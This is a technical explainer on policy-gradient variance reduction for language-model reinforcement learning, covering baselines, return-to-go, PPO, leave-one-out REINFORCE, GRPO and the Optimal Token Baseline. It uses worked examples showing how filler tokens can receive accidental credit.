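# How variance reduction in policy gradients affects which tokens are reinforced

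## How a language model learns from one score per answer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something rates the result, and an optimizer makes well-rated behaviour more likely. AI developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text. The model answers a prompt and receives a number called the reward. The reward comes either from a reward model, which has learned from human or AI preferences to predict how good an answer is, or from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Usually the whole answer gets a single reward, however long it is.

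The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the probability of each token. The answer's single score therefore has to become a push, up or down, on every token in the answer, including tokens that had nothing to do with the score. These pushes are noisy, and methods for making them less noisy are called variance reduction. Some of these methods leave the average push on each token unchanged. Others change it, which can teach a model to write longer or shorter answers, or to pad them with filler, meaning tokens that could be deleted without changing the answer's content or correctness.

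### From expected reward to token scores

Write x for the prompt and y = (y_1, …, y_T) for an answer of T tokens. Let h_t be the text so far at position t, meaning the prompt plus the first t−1 tokens. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Viewed as this distribution over next tokens, the model is a policy, π. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

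p(y | x) = π(y_1 | h_1) · π(y_2 | h_2) · … · π(y_T | h_T)

Training tries to raise the expected reward J, which is the sum over all possible answers of p(y | x) · R(y). Take the gradient ∇ with respect to the model's weights. The reward of a given answer does not depend on the weights, so only the probability changes:

∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇p(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. Nor can anyone estimate it directly by sampling, since, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, it does not yet have the form of an average over the model's own answers. The identity ∇p = p · ∇log p repairs that. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which gives the policy gradient:

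∇J = E[ R(y) · (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) ], where s_t = ∇log π(y_t | h_t)

Statisticians call s_t the score of the sampled token, which is unrelated to the reward. It is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. The REINFORCE algorithm samples an answer, adds up the scores of its tokens, multiplies the sum by the reward, and averages the result over a batch. Williams (1992) proved in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* that the average update is proportional to the true gradient when there is one reward at the end of an episode and every weight has the same learning rate.

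The whole of R goes to every token. Williams reported that the episodic version was especially slow in simulations, and found this unsurprising because that version credits or blames all past steps alike. Treating the answer as T separate actions or as a single large one makes no difference here. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for the single-action view because it is simpler, but Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that with one final reward the plain estimators for the two views are the same expression.

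### A worked example with one useful choice and one useless one

A very small model is enough to check most claims about variance reduction by hand. Its answers involve two choices.

Token 1 is right or wrong with probability 1/2 each, and it alone determines the reward. The reward R is 1 if the token is right and 0 if it is wrong. At token 2, the model either stops, for a total length of 2, or begins a run of eight filler tokens and then stops, for a total length of 10, with probability 1/2 each. Every later token has probability 1, so its log-probability is constant and its score is zero.

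Let θ be the logit of filler minus the logit of stopping, where logits are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The probability of filler is then 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 1/2 at θ = 0. Williams showed that the score for a two-way choice is the outcome (here 1 for filler and 0 for stopping) minus the probability of filler. At θ = 0, the score is therefore +1/2 when the model picks filler and −1/2 when it stops. Increasing θ makes filler more likely.

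| Token 1 | Token 2 | Length | R | Score for θ | R × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | stop | 2 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| right | filler | 10 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| wrong | stop | 2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| wrong | filler | 10 | 0 | +1/2 | 0 |

Each row has probability 1/4. The last column averages to zero, which matches the true gradient with respect to θ, because filler has no effect on the reward. A method is biased if its average update to θ is not zero, and the sign of that average gives the direction of the bias.

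Token 1 has its own logit (right minus wrong), with the same scores of ±1/2. The push on this logit is +1/2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so it averages 1/4, which is again the true gradient. The push has a variance of 1/16, compared with 1/8 for the push on θ, so two thirds of the update's total variance comes from the choice that does not affect whether the answer is right.

### Return-to-go and its condition

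Some training set-ups also pay rewards along the way. In the standard arrangement for learning from human feedback, as Ahmadian and colleagues describe it, the reward model's rating arrives only at the token that ends the answer, but every token also carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (the KL penalty). Write r_t for the reward at token t, so that R is the sum of them all. A token written at position 50 cannot have changed a penalty incurred at position 10, and it seems odd to credit it with that penalty. The alternative is to credit it with its return-to-go, the rewards from its own position to the end:

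G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

The swap leaves the average update alone. Let C_t be the sum of the rewards before position t. Given the text so far, C_t is a known number and only the next token is still random. Averaged over that token, the score is zero:

Σ π(a | h_t) · ∇log π(a | h_t) = Σ ∇π(a | h_t) = ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So C_t · s_t averages to zero, and dropping it changes only the variance.

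The argument requires C_t to be known at the moment of choice, so earlier rewards must not depend on the current choice or on later ones. Williams called such a reward causal. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) give the general rule, which multiplies the score of each sampled variable by the sum of all the costs that variable influences. In an ordinary sequence of events, the costs a choice influences are the ones that come after it, which is why the condition is rarely mentioned.

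OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its tutorial on reinforcement learning, illustrates the failure with a person who is equally likely each morning to go for a jog or go to work early. Knowing what happened yesterday doesn't change those odds, but knowing that the person went to work early rules out a jog. When a reward carries information about a choice, the score of that choice no longer averages to zero given that reward.

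With language models, this can happen when someone computes the rewards after the answer is complete and then assigns them to earlier positions. For example, if a reward R is spread evenly over the answer's T tokens, each token receives R/T. The reward at token 1 then depends on T, which is not determined until the model stops generating.

If the only reward comes at the end, G_t equals R at every position, so using return-to-go makes no difference. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual assumption of zero reward before the last token is unnatural, since a reader can grasp the point of an answer well before its end. It also proves that the assumption doesn't change the average gradient. Suppose each token has a true but unobservable reward, and these rewards add up to R. Crediting every token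 with R then gives token t too much credit by exactly C_t, and C_t · s_t averages to zero.

Crediting a token for reward it did not affect adds variance. In the worked example, token 1 determines the reward. If a checker gave that reward immediately after token 1, the return-to-go at token 2 would be zero, and the pushes of ±1/2 on θ would disappear without changing the average. Jang explains that AI labs seldom get this benefit because whether an answer is helpful, or whether code passes its tests, is a property of the whole text, and rewards for single tokens are hard to specify well.

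### What it means to reinforce a token

*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) describes the update as one that "reinforces" samples that led to a good outcome. People use the word for what happens in a single sample, what happens on average, and what the model has learned by the end of training, so a token can be reinforced in one sense but not another.

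In a single sample, the push on a token is its advantage times its score. The advantage is the return R minus a baseline, which is used to reduce noise. The worked example has no baseline so far, so the advantage is just R. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the example, a right answer that contains filler pushes θ up by 1/2. Such answers do reinforce filler, and they make up a quarter of all answers, but they are not evidence of bias, because right answers without filler push θ down by 1/2 equally often.

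The average push is the expectation over all the answers the model might have written. Bias is the difference between that average and the true gradient of expected reward. Variance is the spread around the average: the expected squared distance between the update and its mean, added up over all the weights. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, write out how the two combine when a batch contains N independent groups of answers, one group per prompt:

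expected squared error = (size of the bias)² + variance of one group / N

Averaging over more answers reduces the variance of the update but not its bias. With eight independent answers in the example, the average push on θ has a standard deviation of about 0.125, half the size of the true signal on token 1. With 800 answers, the standard deviation is about 0.0125. A bias of 0.05 toward filler would go unnoticed with eight answers, but with 800 it would be four times the standard deviation. Bias also depends on the reference update it is measured against. *COPC* uses a reference that already divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so an update that is unbiased in that sense can still differ from the gradient of expected reward.

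What the model learns over many updates depends on both the average push on θ and the variance of that push. Even if the average push is zero, θ still changes randomly. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, each update uses one answer, and accuracy stays at one half. After 100 updates, θ has a standard deviation of about 0.35. A shift of that size puts the probability of filler at about 41% or 59%, depending on its direction. One training run may therefore produce a wordier model than another, even though the updates favor neither outcome on average. Williams discussed a more extreme case, in which a learner with two actions always moves toward the better one in expectation but still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

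In a real network, unlike in the example, tokens share weights, so changing one token's probability also changes the probabilities of others. A phrase can therefore become more common even if it was never directly reinforced.

### Why noise grows with answer length

The update from one answer is a sum of T terms, R · s_t, one for each token. Its variance is the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the covariances of the T(T−1)/2 pairs of terms. Jang published this count to correct his earlier statement that treating tokens as separate actions makes the variance grow quadratically. He now writes that quadratic growth is the worst case, and that it depends on the length of the sequence, however one describes the actions.

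How close practice comes to the worst case depends on the covariances. If every answer received the same reward, they would be zero by the argument behind return-to-go, because given the text so far, the earlier score is a known vector and the later one averages to zero. Covariances arise only to the extent that the reward is correlated with particular combinations of choices. Without them, the variance grows linearly with the number of tokens. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) assume that the variance of an answer's gradient is proportional to its length. To check this, they had Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, generate 128 answers to a randomly chosen mathematics question, and computed each answer's gradient in the attention layers nearest the output. The squared distance from the mean gradient rose roughly in proportion to length.

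The noise in an update can grow without the useful part growing. The worked example could have 100 more choices between token 1 and token 2, each an even toss-up between two wordings, with its own logit and no effect on the reward. Each would add 1/8 to the variance of the update and nothing to its average. In the original example, averaging over three answers brings the standard deviation of the whole update down to 1/4, the size of the true signal. With the extra choices, it would take about 200 answers.

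Ahmadian and colleagues argue that high variance is less of a problem in fine-tuning than in other reinforcement learning, because a model that has already learned to write puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. The formula for a two-way choice supports this. If one option has probability p, the average squared score (the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit) is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99 to 1. A long stretch of predictable text therefore adds little noise, and the total depends mainly on how many times the model could easily have chosen a different token.

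Their evidence comes from dialogue and summarization. Gradient noise appears to be a bigger problem for agents that take many steps in an environment. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes the instability of long-horizon training to gradient noise that builds up over the interaction, with rare actions contributing disproportionately. Both accounts are probably right about their own settings.

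### PPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO

Most of the research on language models uses one of three algorithms, or a variant of one, in place of the plain update.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps on each batch of answers. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips this ratio, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, typically by 20%. The advantages come from a critic, a learned network that predicts the expected return from a partial answer, so they can differ between tokens in the same answer.

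Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) does not use a critic. The model writes k answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other k−1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of the average makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/3.

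Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares answers to the same prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The AI company DeepSeek introduced it for mathematical reasoning. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average reward, including the answer's own, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so the same four rewards give advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio, and its original form also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Lambert shows that without the clipping and the two divisions, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by the constant (k−1)/k, where k is the number of answers in the group.

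## Baselines and why they leave the expected update unchanged

PPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO all subtract a baseline from an answer's reward. Suppose a reward model rates every answer to some prompt between 7 and 9. Without a baseline, every sampled token gets a strong upward push, even in bad answers, and the model learns only from the small differences between pushes. With a baseline of 8, answers rated above 8 push their tokens up and answers rated below 8 push theirs down. Subtracting the baseline changes the individual pushes but leaves their average the same.

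### The proof and its conditions

Subtracting a baseline b_t from the reward for token t changes the push on that token by −b_t · s_t. If b_t depends only on the prompt and the tokens before t, it is a constant given that text, like the earlier rewards in the argument for return-to-go. The score s_t averages to zero over the model's draws of token t, so b_t · s_t does too, and the average push stays the same. This holds even if the baseline predicts the reward poorly. A baseline of −1,000 would also leave the average push unchanged, although the noise would be enormous. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the same proof for a constant baseline and credit the result to Williams.

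The baseline can also use other answers to the same prompt, because the model samples them independently. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) state that the baseline for a whole answer must be independent of that answer, given the prompt. The proof also assumes that the model being trained generated the answer. If an older copy generated it and the trainer clips each token's probability ratio, the weighted scores generally no longer average to zero, and a group-mean baseline can then add bias.

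Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the baseline term as a control variate, a quantity of known mean that one subtracts from an estimate to make it less noisy. If f is the original estimate and φ is the control variate, then

Var(f − φ) = Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, φ) + Var(φ)

The subtraction reduces variance only when twice the covariance exceeds the variance of φ. A poorly chosen baseline therefore makes the update noisier, even though it adds no bias.

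### The baseline with the least variance

Because the average push does not depend on b, the baseline with the least variance is the one with the smallest mean squared push. For one token, given the text so far, that quantity is E[ ‖s_t‖² · (G_t − b)² ], where ‖s_t‖² is the squared length of the score vector and G_t is the return-to-go. This is a quadratic in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

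b* = E[ ‖s_t‖² · G_t | h_t ] / E[ ‖s_t‖² | h_t ]

The optimal baseline is thus an average of the return that gives more weight to tokens with large scores. Greensmith and colleagues derive it for a more general setting and show that any other baseline b adds E[‖s_t‖²] · (b − b*)² to the variance. Replacing s_t with the sum of the answer's scores and G_t with R in the same formula gives the best single baseline for a whole answer.

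Using the expected return as the baseline minimizes variance only if the return is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score. Textbook-style accounts often omit this condition. For instance, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the expected return from the current text as the variance-minimizing baseline.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model chooses option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The score for the logit of A is 0.1 when the model picks A and −0.9 when it picks B. Greensmith and colleagues show that with two options, the optimal baseline weights each option's reward by the probability of the *other* option. Here that gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.

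| Baseline | Push after A | Push after B | Mean push | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 (expected reward) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 (optimal) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In this case the expected reward is a much worse baseline than none, but using it is still the safer habit. If the rewards were 8 and 7, the variance would be 0.0576 with the expected reward as the baseline and about 4.5 without one. In a small simulation with three states, Greensmith and colleagues found that the expected value did better than no baseline and that the optimal baseline did better than both.

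Han and Hu argue that the mean reward may be far from the optimal baseline for language models. The mean is optimal when the squared score of a whole answer is uncorrelated with its reward. But the squared score grows with the answer's length, and length tends to correlate with reward, so the two are probably correlated. Han and Hu do not measure how much variance this adds.

### Accidental credit for filler

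In the worked example, token 1 decides the reward and token 2 decides whether the answer contains filler. The table gives the push on θ, the logit for filler, under three baselines. The first is zero, and the second is the expected reward for the prompt, 1/2. The third is the expected reward given the text so far, which at token 2 is 1 if token 1 was right and 0 if it was wrong. All three meet the condition in the proof, since the only token any of them depends on is token 1, which comes before token 2.

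| Answer | No baseline | Baseline 1/2 | Baseline that depends on token 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, stop | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| right, filler | +1/2 | +1/4 | 0 |
| wrong, stop | 0 | +1/4 | 0 |
| wrong, filler | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| **Mean push** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean squared push** | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |

The answer-level baseline halves the accidental credit that filler gets in right answers, but wrong answers now move θ too, by the same amount in the opposite direction. The prefix-aware baseline removes the accidental credit from every sample. The reward is already determined when the model reaches token 2, so the baseline equals the reward and token 2 gets no credit.

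At token 1, a baseline of 1/2 makes the push 1/4 whether the token is right or wrong. The variance of the whole update therefore falls from 3/16 with no baseline to 1/16 with the answer-level baseline, and to zero with the prefix-aware one. The difference between the two baselines grows with the number of irrelevant choices. If the answer also had 100 50/50 choices between equivalent wordings, each would add 1/16 to the variance under the answer-level baseline and nothing under the prefix-aware one.

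In practice, a trainer has to estimate the expected reward for each partial answer, usually with a critic. Errors in that estimate increase variance but add no bias, as long as the trainer uses the estimate only as a baseline and still multiplies the score by the full observed return.

### Baselines that depend on the token

If the baseline depends on the token whose score it multiplies, it is no longer a constant and the proof fails. Subtracting it changes the average push by

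−Σ π(a | h_t) · b(h_t, a) · ∇log π(a | h_t) = −Σ b(h_t, a) · ∇π(a | h_t)

which is generally not zero. The extra term makes tokens with a high baseline less likely.

For example, someone might predict an answer's reward from its finished length and use the prediction as a baseline. In the worked example, suppose the prediction is 0.7 for answers with filler and 0.5 for answers without. The average push on θ is then −0.05, so training discourages filler even though filler has no effect on the reward. If the prediction were too low for long answers, training would encourage filler instead.

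*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard correction, which is to add back the gradient of the average baseline. In the example, this adds 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 and returns the average update to zero. The correction matters most for the baseline that looks most accurate, the expected return given the token. Subtracting that baseline makes the average update before correction zero for every token, useful or not, so the correction has to supply the whole gradient. Computing the correction exactly would require the expected return for every token in the vocabulary.

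Several research groups had proposed baselines that depend on the chosen action because, in principle, these can remove more variance than baselines that depend only on the situation before the choice. Tucker and colleagues split the variance into three parts, which come from the situations the system reaches, the action it chooses there, and everything that happens afterwards. The baseline affects only the part due to the chosen action, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would eliminate that part.

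"The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning" estimated the three parts of the variance on a simple point-mass problem and on simulated robots. With plain returns, later events contributed so much more variance than the action that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped little. When a learned value estimate reduced the noise from later events, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but the ones actually trained did no better than ordinary baselines.

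The earlier papers had nevertheless reported large gains, so Tucker and colleagues read the code. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term of the update but not the correction term, which biased the update. With consistent scaling, Q-Prop performed about as well on the robots as TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. Another group had reported reducing variance by up to six orders of magnitude, but its comparison used a poorly fitted value estimate, and adding an ordinary baseline gave a comparable reduction. That group's code also fitted the baseline to the same batch of data it used for the update, which introduced bias. A flexible enough network could match every return in the batch, leaving no difference between returns and baseline to learn from. The biased version scored best on one robot but was unstable on the other.

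These results come from robot control. Tucker and colleagues expected action-dependent baselines to do better where a single action strongly affects the return, as it may in some language tasks. Their finding about the code applies more widely, since a method's designers can attribute a gain to lower variance when it actually comes from bias.

### Group averages

GRPO's group average includes the answer's own reward, so it fails the independence condition that the leave-one-out average meets. The only effect is to multiply the average update by the constant factor that Lambert describes, 1 − 1/k for a group of k answers. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) explains that an answer's own reward makes up 1/k of its baseline, so the subtraction cancels 1/k of the gradient. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the resulting estimator biased, which is correct under the usual definition. But the bias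 changes only the length of the average update, not its direction, and Han and Hu point out that the learning rate absorbs it. The factor is the same for every token in the group, so it cannot shift credit between filler and other tokens. It would matter if prompts had groups of different sizes, because a prompt with two answers would keep half of its gradient while one with 16 would keep 15/16.

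A group average is also a noisy estimate of the expected reward. In the worked example, the leave-one-out baseline with k sampled answers gives a mean squared push on θ of (1/16) · k/(k−1). With two answers this is 1/8, no better than with no baseline. With eight it is about 1/14, close to the 1/16 from using the exact expected reward as the baseline.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out update as an average over pairs of answers. If S_i is the sum of the scores in answer i, each pair contributes

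½ · (S_i − S_j) · (R_i − R_j)

A pair of answers with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. If two answers begin with the same words, the scores of those words cancel, so the update does not directly raise or lower the probability of an opening phrase that every answer in the group shares, even if the phrase is useless.

Using this form, Zhou and colleagues prove that the squared error of the update matches that of an update whose baseline is the true expected reward, apart from a term that shrinks as 1/k². They also prove that, for large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better. The second result assumes that the squared size of the score is uncorrelated with the reward, which Han and Hu dispute. Zhou and colleagues support the assumption by citing the success of PPO and other methods that use the expected return as a baseline. That success is evidence that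 the expected return is a useful baseline, but not necessarily the best one.

### Does a group average underrate hard prompts?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, compare each answer's group-relative advantage with its true advantage, which is the reward minus the model's real success rate p on the prompt. They claim that when rewards are 0 or 1, the group-relative advantage is on average too low on hard prompts (p below 1/2) and too high on easy ones. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts.

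The theorem applies only to groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Yang and colleagues state this restriction and add that the average error over all groups is zero. They leave out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong because every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

For a prompt with p = 1/4 and groups of four, about 68% of groups are mixed. Their average success rate is 0.362, because they exclude the many groups in which every answer is wrong. The baseline in mixed groups is therefore 0.112 too high on average. In the 32% of groups that are all wrong, the baseline is 0, which is 0.25 too low. Averaged over all groups, including the rare all-right ones, these errors cancel exactly.

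It doesn't follow that the update is biased in mixed groups. Since uniform groups contribute nothing, the average update from mixed groups is the average over all groups divided by the probability of a mixed group. It points in the same direction and is merely longer. Some trainers draw fresh prompts until they have a full batch of mixed groups. Prompts that seldom produce a mixed group then appear less often, by the same factor by which their updates are longer, and the two effects cancel. The balance between prompts would change if the trainer kept resampling one prompt until it got a mixed group, but in that case very hard prompts would get more weight, not less. (All this is for advantages that the trainer does not divide by the group's standard deviation.)

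Yang and colleagues also prove that right answers to hard prompts get too small an advantage in mixed groups. In the example, the average advantage in these groups is 0.571, while the true advantage is 0.75. The shortfall comes from including the answer's own reward in the baseline, which reduces the average over all groups to 0.75 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.5625. Counting only mixed groups makes the shortfall slightly smaller. With a leave-one-out baseline, the average in mixed groups is 0.762, slightly above the true value.

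Given mixed groups, the advantages do have an error that depends on difficulty, but it does not bias the average update. Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's accuracy across batches and gives more weight to the advantages on hard prompts. They report that it improves GRPO and several variants on five mathematical benchmarks. These gains may well come from weighting hard problems more heavily, which changes the training objective and can be worthwhile even if there is no bias to correct.

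### The Optimal Token Baseline

Group averages give every answer the same weight in the baseline, whereas the formula for b* gives more weight to answers with large scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, apply this idea separately at each position in the answer. Their method first adds up the squared sizes of an answer's scores so far, a sum they call the realized energy:

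W_t = ‖s_1‖² + ‖s_2‖² + … + ‖s_t‖²

The baseline at position t is then the average return-to-go over the group's answers, weighted by realized energy:

B_t = Σ_i W_t(i) · G_t(i) / Σ_i W_t(i)

Suppose a group has one right and one wrong answer, with energies of 1 and 3 respectively at position 10. The baseline there is 0.25, so the right answer's token has an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong answer's token has an advantage of −0.25. If the energies are 6 and 4 by position 100, the baseline is 0.6 and the advantages are 0.4 and −0.6. So tokens in the same answer can have different advantages without a critic, and at each position the answer with more accumulated energy has the advantage closer to zero.

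Computing ‖s_t‖² exactly would take a separate backward pass through the network for every token. Li and colleagues substitute the gradient with respect to the logits, which is a vector with 1 at the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector π of the model's probabilities. Its squared length is

ŵ_t = 1 − 2π(y_t) + ‖π‖²

where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. The model has already computed these probabilities. For a choice between two tokens, ŵ is 0.5 at even odds. At odds of 99 to 1, it is 0.0002 if the model picks the likely token and about 1.96 if it picks the unlikely one. A long run of predictable filler would therefore add very little to an answer's energy.

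The weights change with position, but the baseline does not use the tokens generated so far in a particular answer. In the worked example, all answers have the same energy at token 2, so the method reduces to the group average. Even with a very large group, the mean squared push on θ would be 1/16, as with any answer-level baseline, and filler would still get accidental credit.

The practical version also includes the answer's own return. Li and colleagues describe the resulting bias as negligible, of order 1/N for groups of N answers, and compare it to the bias of GRPO's group mean. The comparison is too generous, because a group mean shrinks every advantage by the same factor, while this baseline shrinks each answer's advantage by that answer's share of the total energy. That share differs between answers and depends partly on the token the model has just drawn, so the bias can change the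 direction of the average update, especially in small groups. verl's *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)* (2026), the documentation for an implementation in an open-source training library, notes that with one answer per prompt the baseline equals the return. By the same formula, if one answer in a group is longer than all the others, its tokens after the others have ended get no push.

The baseline is also optimal only under several approximations. The exact optimum for position t involves products of the scores at different positions, and computing them would require storing a full gradient for every token. Li and colleagues replace these products with the answer's total energy by assuming that scores within an answer tend to point in similar directions. This assumption cannot be strictly true of answers that the model samples itself, because the product of an earlier and a later score averages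 to zero.

They then assume that answers to the same prompt have about the same energy still to come, so that they can use the energy so far. Their plots fit poorly with this assumption, since they show answers overtaking one another in energy as the answers get longer. Even under the assumption, their derivation gives a mixture of the energy-weighted average and the plain group average, and they keep only the energy-weighted part. The logit formula is well founded for the last layer, where the size of the input is nearly constant, but extending it to all the weights requires assuming that the rest of the network passes gradients back evenly in all directions.

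The training results are still strong. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights on mathematics problems, either with text alone or with up to five turns of running Python code. With groups of 16, the method's best score on the AIME 2025 competition problems was 30.3% with text alone, compared with 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for leave-one-out REINFORCE. With Python, it reached 28.1%, compared with 18.5% and 20.1%. Most of the competing runs collapsed, with a sudden jump in gradient size and a fall in accuracy, while runs with the new baseline stayed stable. Groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 but used 66% fewer tokens with text alone and 68% fewer with Python.

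Giving each token its own baseline seems to have mattered mainly in the Python setting. A version with a single energy-weighted baseline per answer scored 30.1% on the same competition with text alone, almost the same as the full method, but only 21.2% with Python. Weighting by the current token's energy instead of the running total did worse in both settings. Li and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that scores point in similar directions, but the comparison does not establish why the running total works better.

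Li and colleagues found that length was a poor substitute for energy. Training collapsed early when they weighted answers by length. Answers of equal length differed widely in energy, and within a group a longer answer could have less energy than a shorter one. This seems to conflict with the VL Norm experiment, in which gradient noise rose roughly in proportion to length, but that experiment measured actual gradients, whereas Li and colleagues added up the logit formula over tokens. Length may predict noise well on average but be unreliable for picking the noisiest of a handful of answers.

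## How baselines, small samples and clipping change what a model learns

A baseline doesn't change the average update at any one step. But training takes hundreds or thousands of updates, and each one changes the probabilities the model uses to generate its next answers. Two baselines can therefore give updates with the same average and variance but still lead to different models. The direct evidence for this comes from bandits, which are problems with a single choice among several options (called arms) and an immediate reward. Researchers have found that clipping may have a related effect in language models, even when the rewards are random.

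### Two baselines with equal variance

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a three-armed bandit with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started with a probability of about 88% on the worst arm and less than 1% on the best. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above the minimum-variance one give the same variance.

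The learner used the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each weight affects the probabilities. With one logit per arm, each update changes only the logit of the sampled arm, by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) / (probability of the arm)

With the lower baseline, the learner quickly settled on a single arm, which in some of the 15 runs was the arm with a reward of 0.7. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best arm, though they could take longer.

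The difference comes from the advantages. Suppose the arm with reward 0.7 has reached a probability of 90% and the other two have 5% each. For the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline is the average of the arms' rewards weighted by the inverse of their probabilities, which is 0.51 here.

| Baseline | Advantage of the arm paying 1 | Advantage of the arm paying 0.7 | Advantage of the arm paying 0 |
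| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 (minimum-variance − 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| 0.51 (minimum-variance) | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.51 |
| 1.01 (minimum-variance + 0.5) | −0.01 | −0.31 | −1.01 |
| 0.68 (expected reward) | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 |

With the lowest baseline, drawing the 0.7 arm makes the learner much more likely to draw it again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behavior. With the highest baseline, drawing that arm lowers its probability, so the learner becomes more likely to try the others.

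Even with the minimum-variance baseline, drawing the 0.7 arm raises its logit. Chung and colleagues prove that, on this bandit, the natural gradient with that baseline converges to a worse arm with positive probability, but with a different, higher-variance baseline it converges to the best arm with probability 1. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees this, because every draw then makes the best arm more likely, either by raising its logit or by lowering the logit of the other arm drawn.

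When rewards are 0 or 1, any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 gives right answers a positive advantage and wrong answers a negative one. The average reward of a group that contains both is one such baseline. Filler can still get credit by accident, because it can appear in both right and wrong answers.

### How far the result carries over to ordinary gradients

The theorem does not carry over directly to the ordinary gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that, for a two-armed bandit, the ordinary gradient converges in probability to the better arm whatever the baseline. Its steps shrink as a choice nears certainty, so the policy does not become fixed on one arm as quickly.

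The learner can still get stuck for a long time. In simulations with the ordinary gradient and three arms that started out equally likely, some runs with the lower baseline failed to reach the best arm in the time allowed, while all runs with the other baselines reached it. When the learner started with a probability of 48.7% on each of the two worse arms, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed. The differences between baselines were smaller when the learning rate was low.

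Chung and colleagues also tested a gridworld, a simple maze in which an agent takes many steps to reach one of three goals. With the natural gradient, lower baselines again made the agent settle on a route early, sometimes one that reached no goal. With the ordinary gradient, shifting the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. Scaling the shift to the size of the advantages had a clearer effect, but this time the higher baseline, which kept the agent exploring, gave lower returns. So the baseline can affect how long an agent keeps exploring, but longer exploration does not always improve returns.

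### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, analyze committal behavior with a measure from earlier work, the committal rate. Imagine that the learner happens to draw the same arm a at every step. The committal rate is the largest exponent α for which

t^α · (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as the number of steps t grows, where π_t(a) is the probability of arm a at step t. A rate of 1 means that the chance of drawing any other arm shrinks like 1/t.

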